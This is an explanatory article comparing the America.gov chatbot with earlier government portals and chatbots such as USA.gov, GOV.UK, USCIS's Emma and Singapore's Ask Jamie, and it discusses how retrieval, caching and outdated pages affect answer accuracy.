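# America.gov compared with earlier government portals and chatbots

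## America.gov and the portals and chatbots before it

America.gov is a U.S. federal government website with a chatbot on its front page. A visitor types or speaks a question, such as how to replace a lost Social Security card, and gets a written answer with links to official pages. President Donald Trump unveiled the site in Washington on September 29, 2026. The same day, he signed an executive order to make it the one place where people use federal services online.

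America.gov takes on the work of four earlier government services, so their experience is a fair guide to where it may succeed or run into trouble. USA.gov, the official website of the US government, points people to the agency they need. Login.gov gives them one account for many agencies' websites. In Britain, GOV.UK puts the guidance and services of central government on a single site. New York City opened its MyCity chatbot in 2023 to answer business owners' questions, and reporters soon found that it gave wrong answers about the law.

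### What a digital front door does

Each federal agency runs its own websites, writes its own guidance and has its own forms. America.gov draws on roughly 29,000 government websites, according to FedScoop's *Trump launches AI-fueled America.gov in bid to tie government services together* (2026). Someone who has lost a passport or had a baby may not know which agency to ask or which page to open. The usual remedy is a portal, a website that leads people to information and services held by many separate agencies. A digital front door is a larger undertaking, a single website or app that a government wants people to visit first for all of its online information and services.

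The phrase “federal front door” has been used in Washington since at least 2015. In *opening the federal front door* (2015), the staff of USAGov, the program that runs USA.gov, asked why people could not complete their tasks more seamlessly, why it was almost impossible to get one straightforward answer out of several agencies, and why it was so difficult to track a request. In December 2021 President Joe Biden directed the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages buildings, purchasing and shared technology for the rest of the government, to “develop a digital federal front door”. GSA was to start with USA.gov and explore bringing in sites such as benefits.gov and grants.gov, according to FedScoop's *USA.gov to serve as ‘digital federal front door’ to shared services*. Trump's 2026 order uses nearly the same words for America.gov.

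A government portal or chatbot can do up to four jobs: find information, answer a question, sign a person in and complete an application. To see how these jobs differ, suppose a woman marries, takes a new surname and wants her federal records to match.

To find information, a person needs to reach the right pages. The Social Security Administration and the State Department, which issues passports, keep separate records of her name. A search box or a good list of topics can lead her to the right pages, which she then reads herself.

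The form a person needs for a new passport depends on how long ago the State Department issued her present one. A guidance page lists every case, and she must work out which is hers. A service that answers her question applies the rule to the facts she has given. This is more convenient and saves her some reading, but the service might misapply the rule, where before that risk was hers.

Signing a user in can involve two separate checks. Authentication checks that the person signing in is the one who opened the account, usually with a password and a one-time code. Identity proofing checks that the account holder is who they claim to be, for instance by comparing their face with the photograph on their driver's license. A user can pass authentication for years without anyone having verified their identity.

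Completing an application means taking the applicant's form, documents and any fee, and carrying the request through to a decision. The website handles only the part she can see. The agency systems and staff that decide an application and carry it out are called the back end. Information about the status of her request also has to come from the back end.

A central team can help people find information and answer their questions using only public web pages, with little help from the agencies that publish them. It cannot complete applications that way, because the agencies hold the records and the legal power to decide. Even a shared sign-in works only where an agency agrees or is ordered to accept it. This is why America.gov could open with search and answers, and why Trump paired it with an order to the agencies about applications and sign-in.

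### Scripted chatbots, language models and retrieval

Governments were using chatbots before the current kind of artificial intelligence. Many of these chatbots are scripted. Staff list the questions they expect and write an answer to each. When a user types something, the software looks for the closest question on the list and returns its answer. "Where do I renew my passport?" and "passport renewal place" should both lead to the same text. Because staff write every answer in advance, they can check it before anyone sees it. However, a question outside the list gets either no useful reply or the answer to a different question.

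A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that has learned from large amounts of text and writes its answer word by word instead of selecting a stored one. It can therefore fluently answer a question that nobody foresaw, including one that involves the user's own circumstances. The user is usually the first person to read the answer, which may include a hallucination, a statement that the model's sources do not support. A hallucination often reads as smoothly as the true statements around it.

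Most builders of LLM chatbots for governments try to limit this with retrieval-augmented generation, or retrieval for short. The system first searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question, then gives the model those passages and the question so it can write an answer from them. If the woman in the example asks about her passport, the search should find the State Department's page on name changes, and the model should answer from that page rather than from what it learned in training. The search can still find the wrong page, or the model can misstate the right one.

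Some questions should go unanswered, and a chatbot may refuse one because of a rule or because it lacks a reliable source. A refusal can also be partial. In *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website*, Scribner (2026) tried one of the site's suggested questions, “How can I invest in my child's future?” The chatbot replied that it could not give investment, tax or legal advice, then described some methods that families commonly use, including the administration's Trump Accounts.

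America.gov appears to retrieve its answers from government websites, although Joe Gebbia, the US Chief Design Officer, described it at the launch as “trained specifically on one official source of truth: The United States Government”. Taken literally, his description would mean that the model's training text came from the government. According to the site, every answer comes from official government websites and links to them. Gebbia also said, as FedScoop reported, that changes to government websites would be available to the platform immediately. That is hard to achieve through training, because a model must be retrained to learn from a new page, whereas a search can find the page once it is indexed.

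### America.gov at launch

The homepage opens with a chat box under the words “Whatever you need from the government, start here”. Users can type, speak or add an attachment, and they don't need an account. The more detail they give about dates, state of residence and circumstances, the more specific the answer is supposed to be. According to Scribner, the site gives directions for tasks such as replacing a Social Security card, registering to vote, changing an address, buying a national park pass, comparing Medicare plans and registering a business.

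At launch, America.gov only gave directions. A user could learn how to replace the card and where to go, but had to leave the site to do it. The chatbot also partly refused questions about money and law, and soon after the launch it began to decline some political questions that it had answered at first. The site does not offer campaign or party information.

Gebbia told CNBC that America.gov runs on Google's Gemini and on Grok, from Elon Musk's AI business. The site does not prominently identify either model. FedScoop could not immediately determine how the government had procured the models, and the White House did not immediately answer its questions about the contracts.

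The National Design Studio built the site, and GSA operates it. Trump created the studio on August 21, 2025, by Executive Order 14338, "Improving Our Nation Through Better Design", and placed it in the Executive Office of the President under a Chief Design Officer. Gebbia, a co-founder of Airbnb, holds that post. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Executive Order & Presidential Actions Hub* summarizes the studio's task as working with agencies on the usability and appearance of their websites and physical premises. The order (Federal Register, 2025) also provides for a three-year temporary organization within the studio, which would lapse in August 2028 on that schedule. GSA is a permanent agency and already runs USA.gov and Login.gov.

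Trump said at the launch that work on the project had begun "almost on day one" of his administration, which would be before the studio existed. He named Edward Coristine as the lead engineer. Coristine came from the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting and technology effort that Musk founded. Trump credited Musk with the original vision of changing government through technology.

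The larger promise is that by early 2027 people will be able “to complete forms, applications, renewals all in one place”, according to the site's “coming soon” page. Gebbia spoke more loosely of plans for 2027 that would let users continue a process on the platform and follow its progress. His example was a person who changes their name after marriage and submits the documents without leaving America.gov. He was promising the last of the four jobs, which for many applications also means signing people in.

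### Executive Order 14432

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to executive branch agencies. It binds them, but it cannot appropriate money, and a later president can revoke it. USA.gov has a firmer legal basis because, as USAGov notes, Congress mandated it in Section 204 of the E-Government Act of 2002.

Trump signed the order behind America.gov, number 14432, "Streamlining Access to Government Services Through America.gov", on September 29, 2026. The Federal Register, the government's official daily journal, published it on October 2 (volume 91, page 63121). The fullest account of its provisions is *America.gov Is Anonymous Until It Isn't* (2026), a post on Bureaucracy Times, a blog that follows the Federal Register.

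The head of GSA, the National Design Studio and the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) must build America.gov and establish it as “the single point of entry for Americans to access covered services online”. OMB is the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management. GSA must also integrate Login.gov into the site to authenticate users.

The agencies must integrate their covered services with the site and finish adopting Login.gov under an existing OMB memorandum. The order also contains privacy commitments, including one against a centralized federal system of records about the American people.

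The order's duty applies to "covered services", which Bureaucracy Times defines as services with more than 100,000 users a year, with three exceptions: tax filing with the Internal Revenue Service, the services of the Department of War (the Pentagon), and those of the intelligence agencies. The duty therefore doesn't extend to small programs, however much their applicants depend on them. The tax exception excludes one of the most common dealings Americans have with their government. State and local services are also excluded because the order instructs only federal agencies, so a newly married woman would still go to her state for a driver's license in her new name.

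The definition determines which services the agencies must connect, but not which questions the chatbot will take. America.gov already explains how to register to vote, for example, although states mostly handle registration.

OMB has until December 28, 2026, 90 days after the signing, to issue a memorandum on implementation. As of early December, it does not appear to have published one. Until it does, agencies lack the detailed instructions that such orders usually leave to OMB, and the public has no list of the services that will move first.

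The sign-in part of the plan is further along because it began before the order. On August 31, OMB director Russell Vought instructed agencies to use Login.gov wherever members of the public sign in to a federal website, with some exceptions. His memorandum M-26-18, *Scaling Use of Login.gov to Deliver a Universal Sign-on for Public Services* (Vought, 2026), leaves out websites that serve only businesses and other organizations, and it encourages but does not require Login.gov in mobile apps. *White House makes Login.gov mandate final with two-year governmentwide rollout* (Kimery, 2026) gives the deadlines as one year for the providers that OMB designates as high-impact and two years for the government as a whole.

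Put together, the announced dates run as follows:

- **December 28, 2026:** OMB's memorandum on implementing the America.gov order is due.
- **Early 2027:** America.gov is to offer forms, applications and renewals.
- **About the end of August 2027:** high-impact providers must have Login.gov in place.
- **About the end of August 2028:** the remaining agencies must have it in place.

America.gov is supposed to start accepting applications within weeks or a few months of the OMB memorandum, well before the first Login.gov deadline. The two dates are compatible if the studio starts with agencies that already use Login.gov, or with forms that need no account. A complete service, with every covered agency connected, is very unlikely to be ready before the later deadlines.

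The order contains a promise that any “super intelligence” used with the portal will be accurate, reliable and transparent. In AI research, superintelligence usually means a system far more capable than any human, but the federal usage is much more modest. On the same day, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which replaces “artificial intelligence” with “super intelligence” (SI) in the language of the executive branch. For now, as Bureaucracy Times points out, the new term has exactly the meaning that federal law already gives the old one.

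### The five systems side by side

The systems differ in scope as well as age. USA.gov is a bilingual portal with a contact center, and it sends people to agencies for anything that requires an account. Login.gov is designed to do one job and offers help only with accounts. GOV.UK comes closest to doing all four jobs, though it relies on a companion service, GOV.UK One Login, for accounts and on government departments to decide applications. For New York, the table covers only the chatbot, not the wider MyCity portal that housed it.

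| System | Opened | Operator | Finds information | Answers questions | Signs people in | Completes applications | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USA.gov | 2000, as FirstGov | GSA | Yes | Through staff-written pages and a contact center | No | No; links to agencies | Running |
| Login.gov | 2017 | GSA | No | No | Yes | No | Running; agencies must adopt it within two years |
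| GOV.UK | 2012 | Government Digital Service | Yes | Through staff-written guidance; trials of an LLM chatbot since 2023 | Yes, through GOV.UK One Login | Yes, for many services that departments run | Running |
| MyCity chatbot | 2023 | New York City Office of Technology and Innovation | Yes, for city business rules | Yes, with an LLM | No | No | Mayor Zohran Mamdani announced its end in early 2026 |
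| America.gov | 2026 | GSA; the National Design Studio built it | Yes | Yes, with LLMs | Not at launch; Login.gov to follow | Not at launch; promised for early 2027 | Running |

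## How portals gather government information

FirstGov, the site that became USA.gov, left existing government web pages in place and gave the public a search engine. GOV.UK's team rewrote existing pages, while California's AskCA regroups services around events in people's lives. Like FirstGov, America.gov leaves pages in place, but it uses a language model to answer questions from them. Its answers therefore depend on what those pages contain.

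Replacing a lost Social Security card shows how much the choice matters. The card carries the number Americans use for work, tax and benefits, and the Social Security Administration (SSA) replaces it for free. A man who loses his card along with his wallet may not need a new one, since many offices ask only for the number. If he does, he must prove who he is, usually with a driver's license, which was also in the wallet. Whether he can apply online depends on facts such as his age and citizenship, and has also depended on whether his state lets SSA check its license records. Federal law limits most people to three replacement cards in a year and ten in a lifetime.

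### FirstGov and USA.gov

FirstGov launched quickly thanks to a donation. Eric Brewer, an internet entrepreneur whose early research the Department of Defense had funded, offered the government a powerful search engine through a nonprofit he had set up. According to USAGov's *History*, President Bill Clinton announced the gift in June 2000 and ordered that an official portal be launched within 90 days. FirstGov went online that September, and GSA renamed it USA.gov in 2007.

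The core of the site was a search index. Software visits public web pages and records the words on them, and when someone types a query, the index returns links to the pages that match best. Nobody at the portal edits those pages. GSA's staff also kept a directory of links by topic, and in time they wrote hundreds of short articles of their own. USAGov's *Find What You Need with USA.gov* explains that the search covered only federal, state and local government pages. The search also carried no advertising. These limits kept out private companies that charge for forms the government gives away, but the search could still return official pages that were wrong.

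A man who had lost his wallet would have searched for "lost Social Security card" and received a list of links, some from the Social Security Administration (SSA) and some from other agencies that mention the card. He then had to pick one and judge whether it was current. A staff-written article was quicker to use because it gave him the main steps and a link to SSA.

In an early fact sheet, USAGov promised that visitors would not need to know which agency to contact. USA.gov could keep that promise only until they followed a link to another site. *To Successfully Rebuild USA.gov, GSA Needs to Better Understand the Customer Journey* (2022), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, described USA.gov as a website that simply redirected people to other government websites. ITIF, which had looked at 4,500 of those sites for a 2017 report, considered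 most of them bad. A better directory would help people reach those sites faster but would not improve them.

GSA rebuilt USA.gov in 2023, partly with money from the American Rescue Plan, the 2021 pandemic relief law. The GSA official whose team ran the site told Federal News Network that visitors could start from a list of topics and “do not need to know how the government is organized”. The new site also had interactive tools, including one that helped people find their elected officials. In GSA's tests, 17 of 18 people found the right official with the tool, compared with 2 of 18 on the old site, according to USAGov's *Introducing the new USA.gov*. Across the tests, people found what they needed about five minutes faster on average, which cut the time by 57% in English and 49% in Spanish.

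GSA ran these small tests on its own product, and the most striking result came from a tool designed specifically for the task being tested. Still, the increase from 2 to 17 is too large to be due to chance. Staff achieved it by working out what people were trying to do and building a page for it, without using a language model.

USAGov counts more than 113 million contacts a year across its websites, social media, email and contact center. Federal websites as a whole get more than 160 million visitors a month, according to FedTech (2026). Contacts and visitors are only roughly comparable, but most people reach federal pages without going through USA.gov. They probably arrive from a commercial search engine, as America.gov's potential users do now.

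### GOV.UK and the single publisher

Britain also had portals alongside the departments' own websites. Directgov, which opened in 2004, gave guidance to citizens, and Business Link did the same for companies. In 2010 the minister Francis Maude asked Martha Lane Fox, a co-founder of the travel site Lastminute.com, to review Directgov. In her letter, “Revolution not evolution”, she called for a central team in the Cabinet Office with absolute control over people's experience of the government's websites. The team would commission information from departments.

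Lane Fox also cited an estimate that moving 30% of the public's contacts with government online could save more than £1.3 billion a year, before costs. Most of that would come from fewer phone calls, letters and office visits, and little from merging websites.

A small team built a prototype of GOV.UK in about twelve weeks in 2011, for roughly £261,000. The team grew into the Government Digital Service (GDS), and GOV.UK replaced Directgov and Business Link on October 17, 2012. The main departments moved their sites to GOV.UK by spring 2013, and more than 300 agencies and other public bodies had done the same by the end of 2014.

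GDS's writers started with a list of user needs rather than simply copying the old pages across. Each entry recorded who needed to do something and why, and they wrote a page only for a need that only government could meet. An expert in the responsible department then checked the facts. If several old sites had explained the same rule, GDS wanted a single page with one owner, and it redirected the old addresses to that page or to an archive.

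Some rules became “smart answers”, in which a visitor picks from fixed choices and the site works out the result. This is an older way of applying a rule to someone's own facts. Staff write and test the logic beforehand, so it cannot make up a rule.

Britain stopped issuing plastic National Insurance number cards in 2011, so it has no exact equivalent of the Social Security card. For people who have lost their number, a short GOV.UK guide suggests checking a payslip or tax letter first, then explains how to look the number up online or ask for it by post. If GSA had GDS's powers, the Social Security card would have one page in this style, and GSA would have removed SSA's older explanations and other agencies' paraphrases of them.

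The British government estimated that GOV.UK saved tens of millions of pounds a year, mostly from no longer running the old sites. By early 2015 people had visited it more than a billion times. Neither figure measures how often visitors found the right guidance, which was the critics' concern.

Many of those critics were specialists. Tax advisers complained that the short new pages left out exceptions their clients relied on, and immigration lawyers said much the same about visa guidance. Internal reviews leaked to the technology press in 2015 harshly criticized GDS's handling of the visa pages in particular. GDS replied that Directgov and Business Link had served most people badly by burying common answers under rare ones. It kept separate, detailed guides for professionals, which departments wrote, and the National Archives preserved the old sites.

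The reply is good for the common case but weaker for someone who doesn't know they fall under an exception, because nothing on a simplified page suggests they should look further. The archive doesn't help them much either, since nobody updates archived pages when the law changes.

Departments had reason to resist because they were losing their web addresses, their visual identity and the final say over wording for which they remained legally responsible. To persuade them, GDS gave each department a section of GOV.UK for its news and policies, and let some bodies, such as the health service, keep their own sites. GDS also had power over departments, because Maude backed the team and the Cabinet Office could refuse them money for separate websites. GSA has never had that kind of power over federal agencies.

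Even with these powers, GDS could not keep the site tidy. Its writers looked after a few thousand of the most-used pages, and departments kept publishing the rest through the same system. By 2024 the government counted about 700,000 pages, and GDS had complained for years about duplicate and outdated ones. GDS has been testing a chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, partly because people struggle to find what they need among so many pages.

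### Life events and AskCA

People in a crisis often don't know which government pages to look for, however well edited each page is. A family whose house has burned down may need temporary housing, tax relief and new copies of all their documents from county, state and federal offices. Many governments have therefore tried grouping pages by life event, so that everything a person is likely to need after a birth, a death or a disaster appears together.

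AskCA is a recent version of the idea with a chatbot. Governor Gavin Newsom introduced it on September 9, 2026, and the prototype grew out of the state's response to the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025. It covers state and local services and starts from events such as finding a job, starting a business or recovering from a disaster. According to *Government, made easier* (California Governor's Office, 2026), the state's Office of Data and Innovation collaborated with Claude, Anthropic's language model, to build the knowledge base from which the assistant answers. Experts from across the state government continually help shape the responses.

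This puts human editors between the agencies' pages and the user, as GOV.UK does, though the agencies keep their websites. AskCA is also a much smaller project than America.gov. California showed early versions to more than 140 fire recovery leaders and wildfire survivors, about a dozen job seekers and more than 100 general testers. It did not publish accuracy results with the announcement. AskCA is still a pilot for adult Californians who sign up, but the state's human resources department planned to open a feature on September 30 that uses the same engine to match a person's resume to state jobs.

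Grouping by event would help the man in the example most if his wallet had burned along with his house. He can learn from a disaster page that he may need a birth certificate or a new driver's license before he can prove his identity to SSA, and which offices issue them. AskCA would have to send him to a federal site for the card itself, because it is built around state and local government services.

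Organizing a portal by life event is convenient for users but makes more work for editors. A change to the rules for replacing a driver's license might affect the pages on disasters, moving house and marriage, and editors have to remember to update all three. People also have problems that do not match any listed event. A chatbot reduces this mismatch because people can describe their problem in their own words.

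### America.gov's 29,000 sites

As far as America.gov's public descriptions show, no central editor reviews or rewrites government agencies' pages before the site's chatbot searches them.

America.gov promises to turn “29,000 websites into one”. *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026) refers to more than 29,000 official sources, which might not mean quite the same thing as websites. Earlier counts of federal websites vary widely. ITIF put the number at around 5,700 in 2022, and by August 2025 the White House put it at nearly 26,000.

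The increase of more than 20,000 websites in three years probably reflects a change in what people counted, since the government could not plausibly have built that many in that time. FedTech refers to 27,000 “domains and subdomains”. A subdomain is a separate address under an agency's main one, often for a blog, a database or a payment page, so an agency with one main website and forty subdomains would count as forty-one. If America.gov counts the same way, many of its 29,000 sites hold no guidance for the public. The number also doesn't show how many pages the chatbot can search, or how many of them are good.

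When Trump appointed Gebbia in 2025, the White House called the nearly 26,000 government websites outdated, Fox Business reported in *Trump taps Airbnb co-founder as 1st government design head*. The complaint was largely about design. A chatbot can get around poor design because users never see the page, but it can't get around outdated text as easily.

Replacing a Social Security card is one of the example tasks on the America.gov homepage. A user can add that they have also lost their driver's license and name the state they live in. A good answer would apply the Social Security Administration's (SSA) rules on identity documents to their situation, which USA.gov leaves users to do themselves. The user would still have to go to SSA to apply.

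The main advantage of this design is speed. Four years passed between Lane Fox's letter and the last big round of agency moves to GOV.UK, and the effort needed a determined minister throughout. Trump created the National Design Studio, and it opened America.gov thirteen months later. Agencies had little reason to resist because none had to give up a website.

### Conflicting, outdated and missing pages

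America.gov gave up editing in exchange for speed. When two old British sites disagreed, the Government Digital Service had to find out which was right before it could publish a single page. The correction then reached everybody, including people who arrived from Google and staff answering the phone. With retrieval, both pages stay online, and the system has to choose between them or combine them each time someone asks a question.

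Suppose SSA changes the documents it accepts for a replacement card. It updates its main page but forgets an old leaflet, and another agency's page for new immigrants still lists the former rules. On a page of search results, the man would see three links and could notice that one was recent and from SSA. The chatbot gives him one answer. If its search finds only the leaflet, the chatbot may repeat it accurately, link to it and still be wrong. Limits on hallucination would not prevent this error, because it is not a hallucination when an official source supports the statement.

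Governing, a magazine about state and local government, makes a similar argument about commercial chatbots. It says they use whatever is easiest to find when official guidance is outdated, scattered or in a format that machines read poorly. This argument is also general, with no measured error rate. America.gov should do better because it draws only on official websites, but that doesn't exclude outdated pages, and federal websites have plenty of them.

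GSA's post announcing the 2023 upgrade of USA.gov now has a banner warning that the information is archived and that names, phone numbers and links may be out of date. Anyone who opens the page will see the banner, but retrieval systems commonly cut pages into shorter passages, and a passage from the middle of the post could reach a language model without the warning.

Page dates can also mislead. USAGov's post about the same upgrade refers to a test version released "last fall", meaning the fall of 2022, but the date at the bottom of the page is June 9, 2026. Software that favors recent pages might treat the post as new, and a model could easily conclude that the new USA.gov opened in 2026. A copy of the older USAGov help page on searching the site is also still online, at a government hosting address separate from USA.gov. These faults do no harm when the subject is a website's history,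 but on a page about benefits they could cause someone to miss a deadline.

A well-built system can reduce the problem. It can rank SSA's pages above all others on questions about Social Security, keep warnings attached to passages and instruct the model to point out conflicts. Current models are good at spotting a contradiction between two passages, but only if the search retrieves both. America.gov could also collect the conflicts it finds and send them to the agencies, which would give the government its first running list of the federal pages that most need correcting.

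Agencies would still have to make the corrections. The 21st Century Integrated Digital Experience Act of 2018 already bars them from creating websites that duplicate existing ones, but no central publisher enforces it the way GDS did. Bureaucracy Times' account of the America.gov order mentions no new duty to clean up old pages.

In early 2025 federal agencies took down thousands of pages to comply with Trump's orders, and a judge told health agencies to restore some of them. A search index may keep the old copy of a deleted page until its software next visits the site, so a chatbot can go on quoting text that an agency has withdrawn. Once the index is updated, the chatbot might refuse the question or answer from a weaker page that mentions the subject, and the user can't tell that a better page used to exist. GDS's redirects at least sent people to a relevant page.

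Some rules were never on federal websites. The man needs his state's motor vehicle office to replace his license, and the fee, form and required documents differ from state to state. Federal pages may summarize such rules, but no federal agency has to update a summary when a state legislature changes the law. America.gov invites people to name their state, which could make a general federal summary look like an answer specific to that state.

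The older USA.gov search had wider coverage because it included state and local websites. America.gov's total of 29,000 sites is close to recent counts of federal sites, so it probably leaves out most state sites. In 2015 USAGov was exploring Open311, a system for requesting services from every level of government, but no such system became a national service. GOV.UK has a similar gap because Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland publish their own guidance on the matters they control.

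### Immediate updates and the two-hour cache

The privacy notice above the chat box allows responses to be cached, meaning stored and reused, “for up to two hours”, FedScoop reported. Gebbia, however, promised that updates would reach America.gov immediately.

According to the notice, America.gov recognizes repeated questions by storing a hash of the prompt, a short code computed from its text, instead of the text itself. The same words always produce the same code, so if someone submits a question that another person recently asked in identical words, the site can return the cached answer without running the model again, which saves time and money.

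The system may be able to read a changed page at once and still give some people an answer it wrote before the change. For example, if someone asks how to replace a Social Security card at 10:00, and SSA announces at 10:15 that its Florida offices are closing for a hurricane, anyone who submits the same words before noon could get the 10:00 answer and drive to a closed office. A person who phrases the question differently would probably get a new answer. The suggested questions on the homepage are the most likely to be affected, because everyone who clicks on one sends the same text.

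The notice says that America.gov may use a person's approximate location, but it is unclear whether the hashed prompt includes that location. If it does not, people in Ohio and Texas who ask the same question could receive the same stored answer, even when the correct answers differ. The National Design Studio may well have dealt with this problem.

A two-hour delay matters little for most questions, especially compared with a leaflet that has been wrong for two years, but it matters during emergencies and on the day of a deadline. Whether updates appear “immediately”, as Gebbia said, depends on how America.gov detects changes as well as on the cache. Search software needs time to revisit 29,000 sites, so instant updates would require America.gov to open the relevant page afresh for each question or agencies to notify it of every change. The White House has not explained whether America.gov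 uses either method.

### What happens to USA.gov

USA.gov is still running. As of early December 2026, neither GSA nor the White House appears to have announced a date for closing it or merging it with America.gov. GSA therefore operates two websites with much the same purpose, and the order calls only America.gov “the unified digital front door to the Federal Government”.

Section 204 of the E-Government Act requires OMB and GSA to maintain an integrated online system through which the public can reach government information and services, arranged by topic instead of by agency. The section does not name USA.gov, so it gives the site limited protection. GSA could argue that America.gov meets the requirement and redirect the old address to it. The law also calls for links to state, local and tribal information where appropriate, an area in which America.gov would need to improve.

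Closing USA.gov quickly would mean losing a Spanish edition that staff write and maintain, and articles that its contact center agents rely on to answer the public's questions. America.gov would also benefit if those articles were maintained, because they are among the few federal pages written to explain several agencies' rules in one place, which makes them unusually good source material for a chatbot.

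## How a government chatbot produces an answer

A US permanent resident (green card holder) asks a government chatbot whether she can spend eight months abroad caring for a sick relative. The chatbot should tell her that she can usually keep her green card if she is away for less than a year. It should also tell her that an absence of more than six months can break the five years of continuous residence she needs to become a citizen, unless she convinces the immigration authorities that it did not.

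Whether the chatbot tells a user about citizenship depends partly on how it works. A scripted chatbot can only return answers that staff have already written, whereas an LLM chatbot with retrieval goes through more steps, any of which can go wrong.

### Emma's stored answers

In *Automated Agencies*, Blank and Osofsky (2023) tried the woman's question on Emma, the chatbot of US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which handles green cards and citizenship. USCIS launched Emma on December 2, 2015, and named it after Emma Lazarus, whose words appear on the base of the Statue of Liberty (USCIS, 2015). The agency's call centers were getting more than a million calls a month, many about things its website already explained.

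Emma uses the words in a question to identify its topic. It then looks for the closest match among the questions USCIS has prepared and displays the answer stored with it, along with links. If the words fit several topics, it offers a choice. For example, “Where is my visa?” brings up a list of visa types.

Staff approve all of this text beforehand. Every federal official whom Blank and Osofsky interviewed in the fall of 2021 said their agency's tool did not compose its own replies to the public. Officials wanted to be sure all the information was correct, and one interviewee linked this to the pressure on agencies to avoid risk.

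Emma classified the woman's question as one about permanent residence. According to its stored reply, a trip of less than a year “usually does not affect your permanent resident status”. The rest of the reply covered abandoning that status and the documents she would need for travel, but not citizenship.

The warning was hard to find on the USCIS website. Emma opened a page on international travel that contained it, but in a tab labeled for trips longer than a year. Emma also linked to a page about physical presence, a separate rule that requires 30 months in the country during the previous five years. A woman away for eight months could easily meet that requirement and still have a problem with continuous residence.

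Emma sorted the question into one category and gave only the stored reply for that category. The reply was accurate about green cards, so the mistake is hard to notice. Blank and Osofsky point out that a lawyer might have considered the other immigration consequences of the trip.

USCIS's own figures would not have shown this problem. In *Emma* (2016), a blog post, the agency reported an average of 456,000 questions a month in English and said that Emma could answer 90% of common questions. It advised users who got a wrong answer to reword the question. By 2020 USCIS was reporting a "success rate" of 93% in English and 90% in Spanish, and said that "I don't know" replies had become much rarer. The rate therefore probably measured how often Emma gave an answer rather than how often the answer was right, so the reply about eight months abroad would presumably have counted as a success.

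Emma was popular, with more than 35 million inquiries by 2020, but it did not substantially reduce calls to the agency.

### Ask Jamie and the Covid-19 questions

Many Singapore government chatbots share the name Ask Jamie. The Government Technology Agency (GovTech) began planning them in 2014, after a survey showed that about half of the queries to agencies were general questions, which usually have standard answers. By 2021 Ask Jamie was on 70 agency websites, each with a version covering that agency's subjects.

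Hirdaramani reports in *Is it time to say goodbye to 'Ask Jamie'?* that staff had to write as many as 10 to 15 wordings of the same question for the chatbot to recognize it. GovTech (2019) also advised the public to put one question in each sentence, keep it short and leave out background details, because the chatbot was looking for keywords. This is reasonable advice for such a system, but it works against anyone whose answer depends on those details.

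Ask Jamie's “No Wrong Door” feature let people on one agency's website get answers from another agency. GovTech's *'Ask Jamie' Virtual Assistant* gives the example of a person asking about primary school registration on the land authority's website and getting the education ministry's answer in the same window.

The health ministry's version of Ask Jamie began answering Covid-19 questions early in the pandemic. Smart Nation's *Responding to COVID-19 with technology* (2020), a government factsheet, reports that Ask Jamie had handled more than 72,000 queries about the virus since February 1.

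In October 2021, the health ministry's chatbot, Jamie, drew public attention for giving irrelevant answers. When a user wrote that their daughter had tested positive for Covid and asked what to do, it advised them to “practise safe sex through the correct and consistent use of condoms, or abstinence”, at least for the length of a female partner's pregnancy. Another user asked where to get an antigen rapid test and was told where to get the polio vaccine, Malay Mail (2021) reported. One exchange received about 3,200 upvotes on Reddit, according to *MOH chatbot Jamie dispenses safe sex advice when asked Covid-19 questions* (How, 2021), and similar screenshots spread on WhatsApp.

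The ministry disabled the chatbot on its website on October 4. It called the replies “misaligned” and said it would carry out a thorough system check. Ask Jamie continued to run on other agencies' websites.

The ministry does not appear to have published a technical cause, but the replies suggest that the matching step failed. The advice about condoms and pregnancy reads like guidance on Zika, a virus that can spread through sex and harm a fetus. It was probably a correct answer to a different question that also mentioned a positive test. Similarly, the phrase "Where can I get" would fit a question about either the polio vaccine or a Covid test.

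Scripted chatbots usually score how well each stored question matches the user's and give no answer if the best score is below a set minimum. Ask Jamie's minimum may have been too low, or it may have scored the wrong questions too highly. A worried parent could see at once that the answer was useless.

### Matching by meaning

Language models can improve the matching without writing any answers. In 2023 GovTech was moving its 88 government chatbots to a new system and had converted 21 when Hirdaramani wrote about the project.

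The new system turns the prepared questions and answers into vectors. A vector is a long list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so texts with similar meanings have similar lists. It then turns the user's question into a vector and looks for the closest stored answer. This lets the system recognize wordings that nobody prepared, including ones in Singlish, the local variety of English. GovTech was also developing a tool to draft new questions and answers from official documents, which a person would review before an agency used them.

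This design solves much of the problem with wording and keeps people in control of the text. It still can't answer a question if the agency has no stored answer for it, or combine two stored answers to fit one person's case.

### The retrieval steps

An LLM chatbot with retrieval searches ordinary pages instead of prepared answers. Designs differ, but a typical system rewrites the question, finds and ranks passages, writes an answer, checks it and attaches links.

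Suppose the woman writes one long message saying that her mother is ill, she may be away for eight months and she hopes to apply for citizenship next year. A model might turn this into two searches, one about green cards and one about citizenship. Rewriting also helps with follow-up questions, because a search for “what about ten months?” would find little of use without the earlier messages. But the rewritten version may leave out an important detail. If it leaves out citizenship, the woman will get much the same incomplete answer that Emma gave, even if every later step works perfectly.

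The system then compares each search with an index of passages from web pages, often using both vectors and keywords. This might produce fifty candidates. A slower but more accurate program ranks them, and the best few go to the model. Retrieval has an advantage over Emma because software can read a warning inside a badly labeled tab as easily as any other text. But the passage on physical presence uses many of the same words as the one on continuous residence, so the system could rank the wrong one first. Conflicting and outdated pages also make this step harder.

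Next, the LLM writes an answer from the chosen passages and the operator's instructions. It could misread the right page and, for instance, tell the woman that eight months away "will" break her continuous residence when the page says it "may". The best current models read short, clear passages well, so leaving out an exception is probably the more common problem. Officials told Blank and Osofsky that their user tests showed people do not read long replies. This creates pressure to keep answers short, and exceptions are easy to cut.

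The model may also lack a fact it needs about the user. For example, someone applying for citizenship as the spouse of a citizen has to meet a different physical presence rule, 18 months out of three years. An applicant might not know that her marriage matters, so she might not mention it unless the chatbot asks.

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has an Interactive Tax Assistant that asks people a fixed series of questions. In January 2021 it covered 55 topics. Blank and Osofsky tested it with the case of a car salesman who wants to deduct the cost of a business degree. It answered that the cost was deductible without asking enough about why he wanted the degree, although the IRS has challenged such deductions in court and won some of the cases. An LLM can ask questions on any topic, but someone still has to make sure that it asks the right ones.

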